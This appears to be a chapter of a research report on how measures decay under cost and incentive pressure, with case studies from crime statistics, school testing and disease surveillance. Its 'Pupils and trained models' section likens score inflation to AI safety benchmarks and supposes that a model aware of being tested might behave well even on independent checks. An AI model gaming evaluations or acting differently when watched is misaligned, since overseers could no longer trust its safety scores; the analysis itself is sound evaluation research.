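England and Wales have two main measures of crime. Police forces record the offences they learn about, so these figures are a by-product of their work. In a survey that began in the early 1980s, interviewers ask a large sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The survey is more expensive and depends on memory. It also misses crimes such as murder, whose victims can't be interviewed, and most crimes against businesses.

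In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime. The Office for National Statistics had found the year before that recorded crime was falling faster than the Crime Survey for England and Wales showed for similar offences, which suggested that forces were recording a smaller share of what people reported. A serving police officer had also told a parliamentary committee that colleagues were manipulating the figures. Later in 2014, police inspectors estimated that forces failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violent offences.

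The incentive view fits this case well. For years the government had judged police forces partly by their recorded crime, so the people who compiled the figures could gain from lowering them. Campbell had described the same pressure on American clearance rates. Poor training and supervision also caused some of the missing records, and inspectors could not always tell these mistakes from deliberate omissions.

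Incentives corrupted the police crime figures, which were the cheaper measure, but did not cause the more expensive survey to be dropped. The survey kept its quality mark because its interviewers worked separately from the police and nobody's promotion depended on the answers. The Office for National Statistics also noticed the problem through the survey. Without it, the fall in recorded crime could have been mistaken for an improvement in public safety.

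Police forces kept publishing their figures without the mark, since the survey could not replace them for rare offences or small areas. Recording then improved, and the number of violent offences recorded by police rose steeply while the survey showed no comparable rise. Much of the increase came from better recording, so the police figures alone would have overstated the rise in violence.

### The same name on weaker data

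In 1982 the Reagan administration told American statistical agencies to cut their spending by 12%, which makes that year a reasonable test of the upkeep view. The cuts included both easy and hard measures. The Census Bureau saved $212,000 by ending its monthly figures on department store sales, a straightforward count covering about 9,500 shops. BLS ended a harder measure, its estimates of what a family of four would need to live at different standards, which needed a major revision it could not afford.

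Agencies tried to protect their main series, GAO found, and often did so by collecting less or checking less. Miller reproduced several examples:

- The survey of crime victims stayed, but with fewer repeat interviews to check the answers, delayed refresher training for interviewers, and face-to-face interviews for only half the sample.
- The national health examination survey moved from every five years to every ten.
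- In a survey of doctors' surgeries, staff had checked the coding of every record and now checked 20%.
- The main health interview survey was due to lose about 4,000 households.

Few of these changes would show in a table of results. The Food and Drug Administration is a heavy user of the health examination data, but when GAO asked an FDA official about the longer interval almost two years after the change, the official had not heard of it. The official thought ten years was too long but not catastrophic.

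BLS removed 11,000 households from the Current Population Survey. Bregger says this did not make the national figures less reliable, because those households had been included mainly to improve estimates for smaller states and local areas. The cut made those local estimates less reliable.

Some statistics had to be dropped because of cost, but influential users often determined which ones were restored. Industry groups saved some by paying for them. The National Peanut Council funded reports on peanut stocks, and the National Turkey Federation funded a count of turkeys in cold storage. A new survey of household incomes and government benefits, which are much harder to measure, lost its funding in 1982 and regained it a year later. By 1984 the administration considered the survey critical and paid for it directly.

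More recently, the public's reluctance to answer questions has weakened surveys even where budgets have held up. Nearly half of the households in Britain's Labour Force Survey sample responded in 2013, but only about 17% did in the summer of 2023. ONS stopped publishing its usual estimates from the survey that October and brought them back in February 2024, labelled as still in development. In the United States, response to the Current Population Survey fell from nearly 90% in the early 2010s to below 70% by 2025.

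A low response rate matters most when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. The resulting error is:

error = (1 − response rate) × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who don't)

If unemployment is 4% among people who answer and 5% among people who don't, a survey with a 90% response rate understates unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. At a 17% response rate, it understates unemployment by 0.83 points, enough to hide the early months of a recession. Statisticians reduce the error by giving more weight to groups that respond less, such as young men. This works only if the young men who answer resemble those who don't. If they differ, interviewing more people at the same response rate would not fix the error.

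Tighter budgets have made recovery harder. In 2025 BLS stopped collecting prices for its inflation index in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo for lack of resources and relied more on estimates to fill the gaps. The index kept its name and monthly schedule. The cost of maintaining data collection best explains these cases, although people's unwillingness to respond contributed as much to the problem as budget cuts did. Governments could not easily stop publishing the indicators because interest rates, benefits and wage agreements depend on them, but this did much less to protect the underlying data.

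## School testing: what happened to skills that were costly to score

Unlike respondents to a labour-force survey, pupils practise for exams, and their teachers decide what they practise. American school tests have lost difficult measures because of weak methods, bad incentives and lack of money. These causes were partly separable in official statistics, but in schools they often worked together.

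### A national test that began with group tasks

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the US government's regular test of a sample of pupils. *Overseeing the Nation's Report Card* (Vinovskis, 1998) traces it to Francis Keppel, the federal education commissioner from 1962 to 1965. Keppel complained that the country could count its school buildings but had no satisfactory way to tell whether children's time in them was effective.

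The first round of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), in 1969, covered citizenship, science and writing. *White Paper on 50 Years of NAEP Use* (Mullis, 2019) reports that the designers planned to test ten subjects twice a decade, among children aged 9, 13 and 17 and adults aged 26 to 35. They wanted more than paper-and-pencil tests, so they included interviews, group problem solving, and performances in subjects such as music. Citizenship alone had forty objectives under nine goals (Norris, *National Assessment of Educational Progress. Citizenship*). In one exercise, teams of nine-year-olds competed to work out what was hidden in a box while trained observers noted how well they cooperated.

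Most of the later losses came with a stated reason:

| Year | What NAEP lost | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Much of its work with novel methods and with people outside school | Budget cut |
| 1978 | Seven of its ten regular subjects, leaving reading, writing and mathematics | New law, after the budget had shrunk |
| 2008 | Theatre and musical performance, from an arts test last given in 1997 | Budget limits; few schools taught theatre |
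| 2025 | About a dozen tests planned for the next seven years | The Education Department's demand for savings |

Historians disagree about the size of NAEP's first budget cut. Mullis writes that the budget was halved in 1974, from $6 million to $3 million. Vinovskis reports a slower decline, from $6 million in 1973 to $3.9 million in 1980. Consumer prices rose by about 85% over those years, so even by his figures, NAEP's 1980 budget had roughly a third of the purchasing power of its 1973 budget.

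NAEP was easy to cut because few people used it. Keppel had hoped to publish results for each state, but school administrators feared unfair comparisons and urged their members to boycott the trials. To win them over, the designers promised not to break results down further than four large regions. Vinovskis argues that this promise secured the schools' cooperation but made the results much less useful to state and federal officials. Many state legislators in the 1970s had never heard of NAEP. By limiting what they reported, the designers had protected NAEP from the corruption that Campbell described, but they had also left it with few defenders.

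Demand returned in the 1980s, when state governors began asking for comparable results to show taxpayers, and state-level testing started in 1990. The National Research Council's *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999) found that many groups wanted NAEP to test more subjects, more often and at less cost. Several subjects came back, but the group tasks in citizenship did not. Footnotes to NAEP's chronology show that its trend line for civics begins with a citizenship and social studies test in 1975–76, after the cut of 1974, so a reader following that line would not learn that the programme had once observed children cooperating.

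The cuts of 2025 followed mass layoffs that left the office overseeing NAEP with only a handful of employees. On 21 April the programme's governing board approved a shorter schedule, and in May 2026 it restored a small part of what it had cut. K-12 Dive (2026) gives both decisions:

| Planned year | Cut in 2025 | Position after May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Science, grade 4 | Still cut |
| 2029 | Long-term trend test | Still cut |
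| 2030 | US history, grade 12 | Still cut |
| 2032 | State results in reading and mathematics, grade 12 | Restored |
| 2032 | Science, grade 12 | Still cut |
| 2032 | Writing, grades 4, 8 and 12 | Still cut |

From 2028, states can also opt into extra results at no charge, including civics for grades 8 and 12. The board's vice chair, Marty West, told Michigan Public (2025) that rearranging the schedule was "not too unusual" in the programme's history.

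Writing is expensive to score, so its removal fits the upkeep view. The long-term trend test fits less well, because it had tracked pupils since the 1970s with fairly conventional questions. KQED reports that the main reading and mathematics tests survived because Congress requires them. Legal protection therefore explains which tests survived in 2025 better than ease of scoring does.

### Vermont's portfolios

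Vermont had no regular statewide test when it began developing one in 1988. Its officials had seen conventional tests distort teaching in other states, so they built Vermont's around portfolios, collections of work that pupils produce during the year. The first full run, in 1991–92, covered mathematics and writing in grades 4 and 8. In mathematics, each pupil submitted five to seven "best pieces", and teachers graded each piece on a four-point scale against seven criteria.

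Rothman (1992) reported that Daniel Koretz, who led an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, considered the first scores essentially meaningless because scorers agreed so little. The state abandoned most of its planned uses of the scores.

In 1993 it brought the scoring to a single site for five days, where teachers compared their marks on sample pieces twice a day. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*, measured agreement as the correlation between two scorers' total marks:

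| Portfolio | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Koretz and colleagues note that people often regard 0.80 as reasonably strong for this kind of test, so mathematics nearly met that standard. The state's education commissioner, Richard Mills, told Education Week (1993) that this proved training could solve the problem. RAND thought writing needed fundamental changes.

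The gap between the subjects is smaller than it looks. On one criterion for one piece of grade 8 work, scorers' marks correlated at 0.50 in mathematics and 0.45 in writing. But a mathematics total combined up to 49 such marks, while a writing total combined only ten. Some of the advantage in mathematics probably came from averaging more marks, which evens out scorers' individual quirks.

The cost of scoring also limited the results. Vermont could afford to score only 30 portfolios per grade and subject from each supervisory union, a group of neighbouring school districts. In grade 4 mathematics, 48 of the 58 unions ended up within 0.1 points of the state average of 2.2, so parents could learn very little from the averages. Koretz and colleagues point out that any test of so few pupils would have had large errors, and that reporting on individual schools would have required more scoring than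 the state could pay for.

Portfolios also took up teachers' time. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reports a statewide survey of mathematics teachers in which more than 80% disagreed that scoring was not too time-consuming. In grade 4, 65% said they were spending less time on computation, and 44% said they were spending less time on subjects other than mathematics and writing. Testing difficult skills can evidently take teaching time away from easy ones. Yet more than 70% of the principals interviewed said their schools had extended portfolios beyond the required grades and subjects. Many schools therefore valued portfolios for teaching even when the scores were poor.

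RAND's summary, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995), also found that the portfolios produced weak data but had promising effects on teaching. The measurement view explains well why the writing portfolios failed, since the state tried to fix their scoring and made little progress. In mathematics, the method was improving when lack of money became the bigger constraint. Federal law later required yearly results for every pupil in grades 3 to 8, and from 2005 Vermont used a standardised exam shared with neighbouring states to meet this requirement.

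### Kentucky's bonuses and sanctions

Kentucky tried something similar with much higher stakes. Its test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), began in 1992 and combined short answers, performance tasks and portfolios. Schools whose scores rose enough could earn bonuses for their teachers, which Education Week (1998) reported could total millions of dollars. Schools that fell short risked sanctions such as outside intervention.

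The test was also expensive. Picus and Tralli (1998), in *Alternative Assessment Programs*, put a dollar value on the time local staff spent on testing in Kentucky and Vermont, and found that the full cost was considerably higher than the states had budgeted. A critical essay from the Hoover Institution cites an estimate by Picus of $120 million to $254 million for Kentucky in 1995–96. The range is wide because the total depends heavily on how teachers' time is valued.

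Kentucky dropped the parts of KIRIS one at a time. The state dropped the performance tasks, which began with group work, in the mid-1990s because it couldn't keep their difficulty comparable from year to year. Lawmakers replaced KIRIS itself after the 1998 tests; by then, critics were disputing whether its gains were real. Writing portfolios, one of the costliest parts, outlasted most of the others. They were kept in the next system and counted toward schools' scores until 2009, when lawmakers ended that after long-running complaints about the time they took.

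### How scores can rise faster than skills

Kentucky's scores on its own test improved quickly. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined how much of the improvement was real. Kentucky's NAEP results could serve as a check because no teacher's bonus depended on them.

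Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to take an average pupil past about 77% of the earlier group. Fourth-graders' reading scores on NAEP barely moved. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on KIRIS were around four times as large.

Researchers call the excess *score inflation*, an increase in scores that exceeds the increase in the skill they are meant to represent. It can happen without cheating. Suppose a subject consists of 100 skills, and pupils have a 50% chance of getting a question on any of them right. The test always draws on the same 40 skills. Teachers notice and concentrate on those, and the pupils' success rate on them rises to 80%. It slips to 45% on the other 60. The test score has gone up by 30 points, but success across the whole subject is now

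0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 45% = 59%

That is a real improvement of 9 points, and the other 21 are inflation.

Making a test match the official curriculum doesn't prevent this, because the 40 skills may all be worth teaching. An article in Education Week (2008) argues that the problem comes from predictable content, format and scoring, and lists Kentucky among the most serious cases. Kentucky's teachers seem to have agreed. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that they credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge. Open-ended tasks didn't prevent the problem once people knew roughly what to expect.

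An earlier study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), isolated the effect of familiarity more directly. It examined a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered within a few years as teachers came to know it. When researchers then gave pupils the old test, they scored about half a year below pupils who had taken it when it was official.

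Texas shows that Kentucky's unusual format was not to blame. The Texas test was mostly multiple-choice, and pupils had to pass it to graduate. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. Depending on the pupils' ethnic group, scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. They accept that the two tests may cover somewhat different skills, and that pupils may try less hard on NAEP. But low effort would distort the comparison only if it changed over the four years.

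More recent gaps are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the country from 2009 to 2024. Excluding the pandemic years, state scores rose on average by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The paper also found that NAEP is a rather noisy check, since about half the variation between states' two-year changes came from error. State tests are more precise because nearly every pupil takes them, but their scores often can't be compared over time. Only 34 of 204 possible state trends were comparable between 2013 and 2015, when many states changed tests.

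*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the view that high stakes inflated scores. It argues that if stakes alone were responsible, score gains would be unrelated to other factors, such as lax security or cheating by teachers. Those factors surely matter, and the evidence from Kentucky can't rule them out. But high stakes also give people a reason to cheat or relax security, so stakes could still be a cause where those behaviours are found.

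An independent check can lose its independence if it comes to rely on the test it is checking. By 1998 Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP had risen 5.9 points, from 211.6 to 217.5, a statistically significant gain. But the share of pupils excluded from the test, mainly because of disabilities, had risen from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to Wise. If the extra pupils would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have reduced the gain to about 3.8 points, just short of significance. Wise used the excluded pupils' KIRIS scores to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the Education Department then confirmed the original gain. The Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* objected that this used a discredited test to validate the test that had revealed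 its flaws. The institute is an advocacy group, but its objection is fair.

### Less time for what the law didn't count

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, extended high-stakes testing nationwide. States had to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8, and schools that repeatedly missed their targets faced escalating penalties. States later had to test science too, but schools' targets did not depend on the results.

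In 2007 the Center on Education Policy, a research organisation in Washington, published a survey that asked officials in 349 school districts, chosen to represent the country, how teaching time in elementary schools had changed since 2002. Officials in 62% of districts reported more time for reading or mathematics. In 44% of districts, they reported cuts to other subjects or activities, such as science, social studies, art or recess, averaging about half an hour a day. These figures come from officials' memories of a five-year period, not from timed lessons.

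To better isolate the effect of No Child Left Behind, Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013) compared states that had already been holding schools accountable for test scores before 2002, where the law changed less, with states that had not. They found that the law moved time from science and social studies to reading, without changing the total time for core subjects.

The multitask model predicts this when only some tasks earn a reward. A count of indicators would miss this kind of loss, because schools could neglect science without any test being dropped. The law even helped keep NAEP going by requiring states that received certain federal funds to take part in its reading and mathematics tests every two years, but it gave no similar protection to civics or the arts.

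### Why so many states chose absence

Congress replaced the law in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act. Critics had said that test scores gave too narrow a picture of a school, so the new law required each state to add at least one other measure of school quality or student success. States could have chosen student engagement, access to advanced courses, or school safety and climate.

Thirty-six states and the District of Columbia chose chronic absence, usually defined as missing at least 10% of school days. Schools already took attendance, and a federal survey had begun collecting chronic absence figures, starting with the 2013–14 school year. The law also required any new measure to be valid, reliable and comparable across the state, to distinguish between schools, and to give separate results for groups such as pupils with disabilities. Attendance records could meet most of those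 conditions at little extra cost.

Absence is worth tracking because pupils who miss a lot of school tend to learn less and are more likely to drop out. But it is an imperfect proxy for school quality because illness, transport and poverty also affect it. A good school in a poor district may have more absences than a mediocre one in a rich district.

The alternatives had worse faults. Several Californian districts had been surveying pupils about traits such as self-control, but the psychologist Angela Duckworth, whose research made "grit" famous, opposed using such surveys to judge schools. Pupils compare themselves with the people around them, so those at a demanding school may rate their own effort lower than equally hard-working pupils elsewhere do. Spending more on the same questionnaire would not have fixed this. The difficulty of measuring such traits therefore explains much of the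 states' choice, and so many settled on the same substitute because the data already existed. Congress had asked for something broader than test scores, but its conditions favoured whatever schools already counted.

### PISA's extra slot

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has found room for difficult skills more deliberately. Since 2000 its Programme for International Student Assessment, PISA, has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, at first every three years. In most rounds it has also tested one new skill, which it calls the innovative domain:

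| Round | Extra skill | Countries and economies tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Problem solving | About 40 |
| 2012 | Problem solving with interactive tasks | 44 |
| 2015 | Solving problems with others | 52 |
| 2018 | Global competence | 27 |
| 2022 | Creative thinking | 64 |
| 2025 | Learning in the digital world | Optional |

The next round, in 2029, is due to test media and AI literacy.

The extra slot allows a new skill to be tested without displacing reading or mathematics. But governments can decline it, and they are more likely to do so when the skill is contentious. Only 27 of the 79 participants in 2018 took the test of global competence, which covers skills such as understanding other people's perspectives. Another 39 gave their pupils only the questionnaire, which asked about attitudes and experiences and had no right answers.

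The OECD also has to make each skill scorable. In 2015, pupils solved problems by exchanging messages with computer-simulated partners, choosing their replies from a list. This gave every pupil comparable teammates and allowed a program to score most of the answers. In 1969, NAEP's observers had watched children work with real partners, who might be helpful or very difficult. The simulation gives more repeatable results, but it is less like working with people.

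The main drawback is the lack of trend data. PISA has tested problem solving three times, but as three different skills with different methods, so the results don't form a series. PISA results also can't show whether teenagers have become more creative since 2022. If the OECD rotated five skills through one slot every four years, each skill would return only after 20 years, when the original questions would probably look dated.

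PISA shows that skills that are hard to measure are not always crowded out of tests. It also supports the upkeep view in one respect, because the OECD has shown that it can build a difficult test for one round but has not yet shown that it can maintain one.

### Pupils and trained models

Kentucky's school tests are a better guide than the labour-force survey to what may happen when a safety score affects a developer's reputation. People answering a survey about unemployment have usually had no training in how to answer, and they gain little from a particular result. Pupils have spent months being prepared for the test by someone who benefits from their scores, and an AI developer can likewise train its model on material that resembles a published benchmark. Refusal rates could then rise on familiar kinds of harmful request while behaviour on long, unfamiliar tasks stays much the same.

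In both cases, training for the test is harmless if the improvement carries over beyond it. A pupil who practises fractions for an exam may get better at fractions everywhere, and a model trained not to use unneeded permissions in a test may also avoid using them in real use. Only a different test that nobody has prepared for can show whether the improvement carried over.

The comparison with school testing is weaker when an evaluation measures a model's propensities. NAEP could expose Kentucky's inflated reading scores even though every child knew they were being tested, but a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to detect tests, might behave well on the independent check too.

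Coaching also lasts longer in a model. Kentucky's teachers had to start again each year with new children, whereas every copy of a model has the same training, and its successor may learn from much of the same data. But testers can run a model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which they couldn't do with a child.

Keeping the questions secret is also harder in AI evaluations. NAEP gives each pupil only a small sample of its questions, so no pupil can tell a teacher everything on the test. A company that runs a model on its own servers could record every question an outside tester sends, unless it has agreed to keep no data.

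## Public health surveillance: keeping watch for rare and hard-to-detect events

A school test covers every pupil in the class, but disease statistics include a sick person only if they see a doctor, the doctor orders a test, the laboratory finds the germ and somebody reports it. If any of those steps fails, the person is missing from the count, just as if they were healthy. Epidemiologists have therefore developed ways to tell whether a low count means that few people are sick or that many cases were missed. The same question applies to a power-seeking rate of 0% in an AI safety evaluation, which could mean that the model didn't seek power or that the evaluation failed to detect it.

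### Nine attributes of a surveillance system

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC, published guidelines for judging surveillance systems in 1988, with seven attributes. German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, added data quality and stability in 2001:

| Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | The system has few steps and is easy to run |
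| Flexibility | Staff can adapt it cheaply to a new disease, definition or test |
| Data quality | Records are complete and correct |
| Acceptability | Doctors, laboratories and patients are willing to take part |
| Sensitivity | The system detects a large share of true cases, or of outbreaks |
| Predictive value positive | A large share of the reported cases are real |
| Representativeness | Reported cases match all cases in time, place and type of person |
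| Timeliness | Little time passes between illness, report and response |
| Stability | The system works without breakdowns and is there when needed |

Two of these have formulas. If A is the number of true cases reported, B the number of false reports and C the number of true cases missed, then

sensitivity = A ÷ (A + C)

predictive value positive = A ÷ (A + B)

Sensitivity is much harder to calculate, because the system's own records don't include the cases in C. Somebody has to look for them elsewhere, for example in hospital files.

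Finding more cases usually takes more work. In 1983 Kentucky's health officials began calling to ask about cases of hepatitis A instead of waiting for reports. The calls cost $4,299 in staff time and phone bills and turned up nine extra cases, or about $480 each. German and colleagues estimate that treating those patients' contacts prevented seven further infections, so the money was probably well spent.

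The extra work can also reduce the number of cases found if doctors are free to refuse it. Suppose a one-page form covers only the textbook symptoms, which 60% of patients have, and 80% of doctors send it in. The system finds 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases. A longer form with a laboratory test would identify 90% of patients, but if only half the doctors complete it, the system finds 45%. The doctors who stop reporting are also likely to be those in the busiest clinics, so the reported cases may be less representative. Simplicity and acceptability therefore conflict with sensitivity and representativeness, which is why German and colleagues tell evaluators to decide which attributes matter most for a system's purpose.

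A system that misses many cases can still follow a trend, as long as it misses about the same share every year.

### FoodNet goes from eight pathogens to two

The Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network (FoodNet) has always taken a lot of work to run. CDC founded it in 1995 with other federal agencies and state health departments, after an *E. coli* outbreak from hamburgers. Its staff regularly contact more than 700 clinical laboratories in ten states and audit them for unreported infections. They cover an area with about 54 million people, or 16% of the US population.

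On 1 July 2025, CDC cut the number of pathogens that the ten states must report from eight to two. According to CDC's *About FoodNet*, the states must still report *Salmonella* and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*, but reporting is now optional for *Campylobacter*, *Cyclospora*, *Listeria*, *Shigella*, *Vibrio* and *Yersinia*. This was still the case when CDC updated its account on 2 December 2026.

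CDC has said publicly that other surveillance systems now cover these infections, and that fewer requirements let FoodNet's staff concentrate on core work. Henderson (2025), in *CDC Slashes FoodNet Surveillance From Eight Foodborne Pathogens to Two*, reports that CDC also cited inadequate funding, and CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* mentions internal talking points that suggested federal funding had been reduced. But Barbara Kowalcyk, a food safety researcher at George Washington University, said that FoodNet's budget had not fallen. She thought the programme had never had enough money to track eight pathogens (*Democrats Overstate Role of Monitoring Program Change in Parasitic Outbreak*, 2026). These accounts differ on whether funding was cut, but they all describe a programme without enough money for the work it was expected to do.

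So FoodNet seems to have narrowed because of upkeep, but ease of measurement does not obviously explain which pathogens it kept. The health department told CIDRAP News that the two it kept were among the top five contributors to foodborne illness, hospital admissions and deaths. That is a reasonable way to choose, though it left out *Listeria*, the third leading cause of death from foodborne illness.

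The work has only partly moved to other systems. *Listeria* and *Vibrio* have dedicated systems. For *Cyclospora* and *Yersinia*, the only other system CDC lists is the national one for notifiable diseases, which relies on doctors and laboratories to send in reports. Minnesota and Maryland said they would continue to track all eight pathogens, but Colorado said it might have to cut back. Most infections will still appear in some official table, but readers will no longer get all eight counts from ten states that searched for cases equally hard.

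### A record outbreak a year later

In 2026 one of the dropped pathogens, *Cyclospora*, caused the largest outbreak of its kind in American history. The parasite causes long bouts of diarrhoea. ABC7 San Francisco's *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reports nearly 20,000 laboratory-confirmed infections since 1 May, more than 16 times the number in the same period of 2025. The previous worst full year had about 4,700. Investigators linked most of the cases to iceberg lettuce.

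Several Democratic politicians blamed the FoodNet cut. *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (Wells and Armour, 2026) quotes a food safety lawyer who said that changes like this allow outbreaks to continue "without being figured out". This explanation fails despite the suggestive timing, because FoodNet measures trends in ten states, none of which was in the main Midwestern cluster. As CDC's *Surveillance of Cyclosporiasis* explains, the agency gets its national figures from reports that clinicians and laboratories send to health departments, and that arrangement had not changed. Most of the experts interviewed for *Democrats Overstate Role of Monitoring Program Change in Parasitic Outbreak* thought the cut had little direct effect. Some thought that losses of specialist staff mattered more; the CDC unit that tests samples for parasites had gone from eleven people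 to three.

The cut did make the outbreak harder to interpret. Reported cyclospora infections had been rising for years before 2026, partly because laboratories had adopted easier tests. FoodNet could have helped distinguish a real increase from the effect of better testing, but Kowalcyk pointed out that nobody there was now doing this for cyclospora.

### More cases from an easier test

Laboratories traditionally identified bacteria in a stool sample by growing them in a dish, which takes days. Newer *culture-independent* tests look for a germ's genetic material or proteins in the sample itself. Many check for a dozen or more germs within hours, including some the doctor had not thought of. Laboratories cannot grow the parasite cyclospora, so the older way to find it is to look under a microscope, and a doctor often had to request that test specifically.

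An easier test can raise the count even if no more people are ill. Suppose 1,000 infected people see a doctor each year. The number of reports is

infected patients × share tested × share of infections the test detects

With the old test, doctors test 20% of the 1,000 infected people and the laboratory detects 70% of the infections among those tested, which gives 140 reports. With the new one, they test 35% and the laboratory detects 90%, which gives 315. Reports more than double, although the number of infected people is the same. An analyst who knows both percentages can recover the true number of infections, since 315 ÷ (0.35 × 0.9) = 1,000. FoodNet surveyed laboratories, doctors and the public to estimate such percentages. The sixteenfold jump of 2026 is too large and sudden for a change of test to explain much of it, but changes in testing could explain most of a rise of 20% or 50% over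 several years.

The new tests also provide less information about each case. A laboratory that has grown the bacteria can compare strains from different patients and find out which antibiotics kill them. German and colleagues describe how Minnesota compared strains and found *E. coli* outbreaks that it would otherwise have missed. A laboratory that uses only the quick test has no living bacteria to compare unless somebody pays for it to grow them from the positive samples.

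Hospitals adopted the tests because patients gain from a faster diagnosis, but epidemiologists had to deal with the resulting break in the data series. HELM's evaluators were in much the same position when they lost calibration, because in both cases the people who caused the break were not responsible for the series.

### Paying for each extra vaccinated child

In the early 2000s, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It relied on the governments' own records, which were available every year. Household surveys, in which interviewers visit families and ask to see vaccination cards, were slower and more expensive.

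In 2008 the epidemiologist Stephen Lim and co-authors compared the two sources for 51 countries that had received these payments:

| | Official reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated by 2006 | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Gavi's payments | $290 million paid | $150 million earned |

The survey estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5.7 to 9.2 million children, but even its upper end is far below the official number. Lim and co-authors also found that the gap between official and survey figures widened after the payments began. Governments can overcount by honest mistake, for example by using old population figures or recording doses for older children, but there is less reason to expect such mistakes to grow when payments begin.

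However, the payments also increased actual vaccinations, not just reported ones. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeated its analysis of Gavi's effects using household surveys instead of official records. It still found that the vaccination rate had risen by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 14 points, and that the share of children with no vaccinations had fallen by 5 points.

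Household surveys can be wrong too. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists four surveys in Nigeria, which put the share of young children with all three doses at 35% for 2007, 68% for 2009, 45% for 2010 and 38% for 2012. Vaccination is unlikely to have nearly doubled in two years and then fallen almost all the way back. In the survey for 2009, 43 of the 68 percentage points came from what families remembered, because only 40% of the children had vaccination cards. The figures for 2007 and 2012 came from the same survey programme and differ by only three points. Repeating one imperfect method evidently gives a more reliable trend than switching between several.

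Like England's police figures, this case supports the incentive view but does not show that incentives displace the expensive measure.

### The surveys that lost their funder

The Nigerian surveys for 2007 and 2012 were part of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). From 1984 the programme ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, asking families about births, deaths, vaccination and other aspects of health. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes the surveys as an independent check on official records. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided most of the money.

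Early in 2025 the Trump administration ended that support. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reports that it cancelled a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029. This disrupted about 60 planned surveys, including those already in progress in 25 countries, according to Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee. The programme had supplied data for more than 9,000 publications, but the people who used the data did not pay for it.

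The programme survived in a smaller form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF, the company that runs the surveys, an emergency grant of $39 million to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Together these come to about $1.2 million a month, compared with about $4 million under the cancelled contract, although governments and other donors also pay for individual surveys. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 15 surveys were under way and ICF had released six new datasets in six months.

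The DHS Program says that the interim funding covers only selected services. Training for national statistical offices and research on methods have stopped, and Jerving reports that ICF has paused the five-yearly revision of its core questionnaire. The old questions remain, so the surveys have not narrowed, but if a new health problem appears, ICF will struggle to add questions about it to every survey.

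The countries with the fewest alternatives are the most exposed. PRB gives the share of the data in the UN's 2024 population estimates that came from these surveys:

| Data on | All countries | Least developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 16% | 57% |
| Deaths of adults | 9% | 48% |
| Fertility | 10% | 24% |

The administration was cancelling nearly half of USAID's multiyear awards by value, and easy and hard questions lost their funding together. Nobody seems to have chosen between them. The case therefore supports the part of the upkeep view that concerns funding, as HELM's closure did, but offers no evidence that costly measures lose funding first. It also shows that a heavily used system can lose its funding if it relies on one donor. A UN task force plans to propose a longer-term arrangement in March 2027, about 15 months before the Gates grant ends. German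 and colleagues warned in 2001 that restarting a discontinued system may cost much more than maintaining it.

### Counting paralysis that isn't polio

Polio surveillance programs have maintained a difficult indicator for decades in some of the world's poorest countries. Most people infected with poliovirus never notice. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and the rate is lower for some types of the virus. Once vaccination eliminates polio from a country, the correct case count is zero, but a country that had stopped looking for cases would also report zero.

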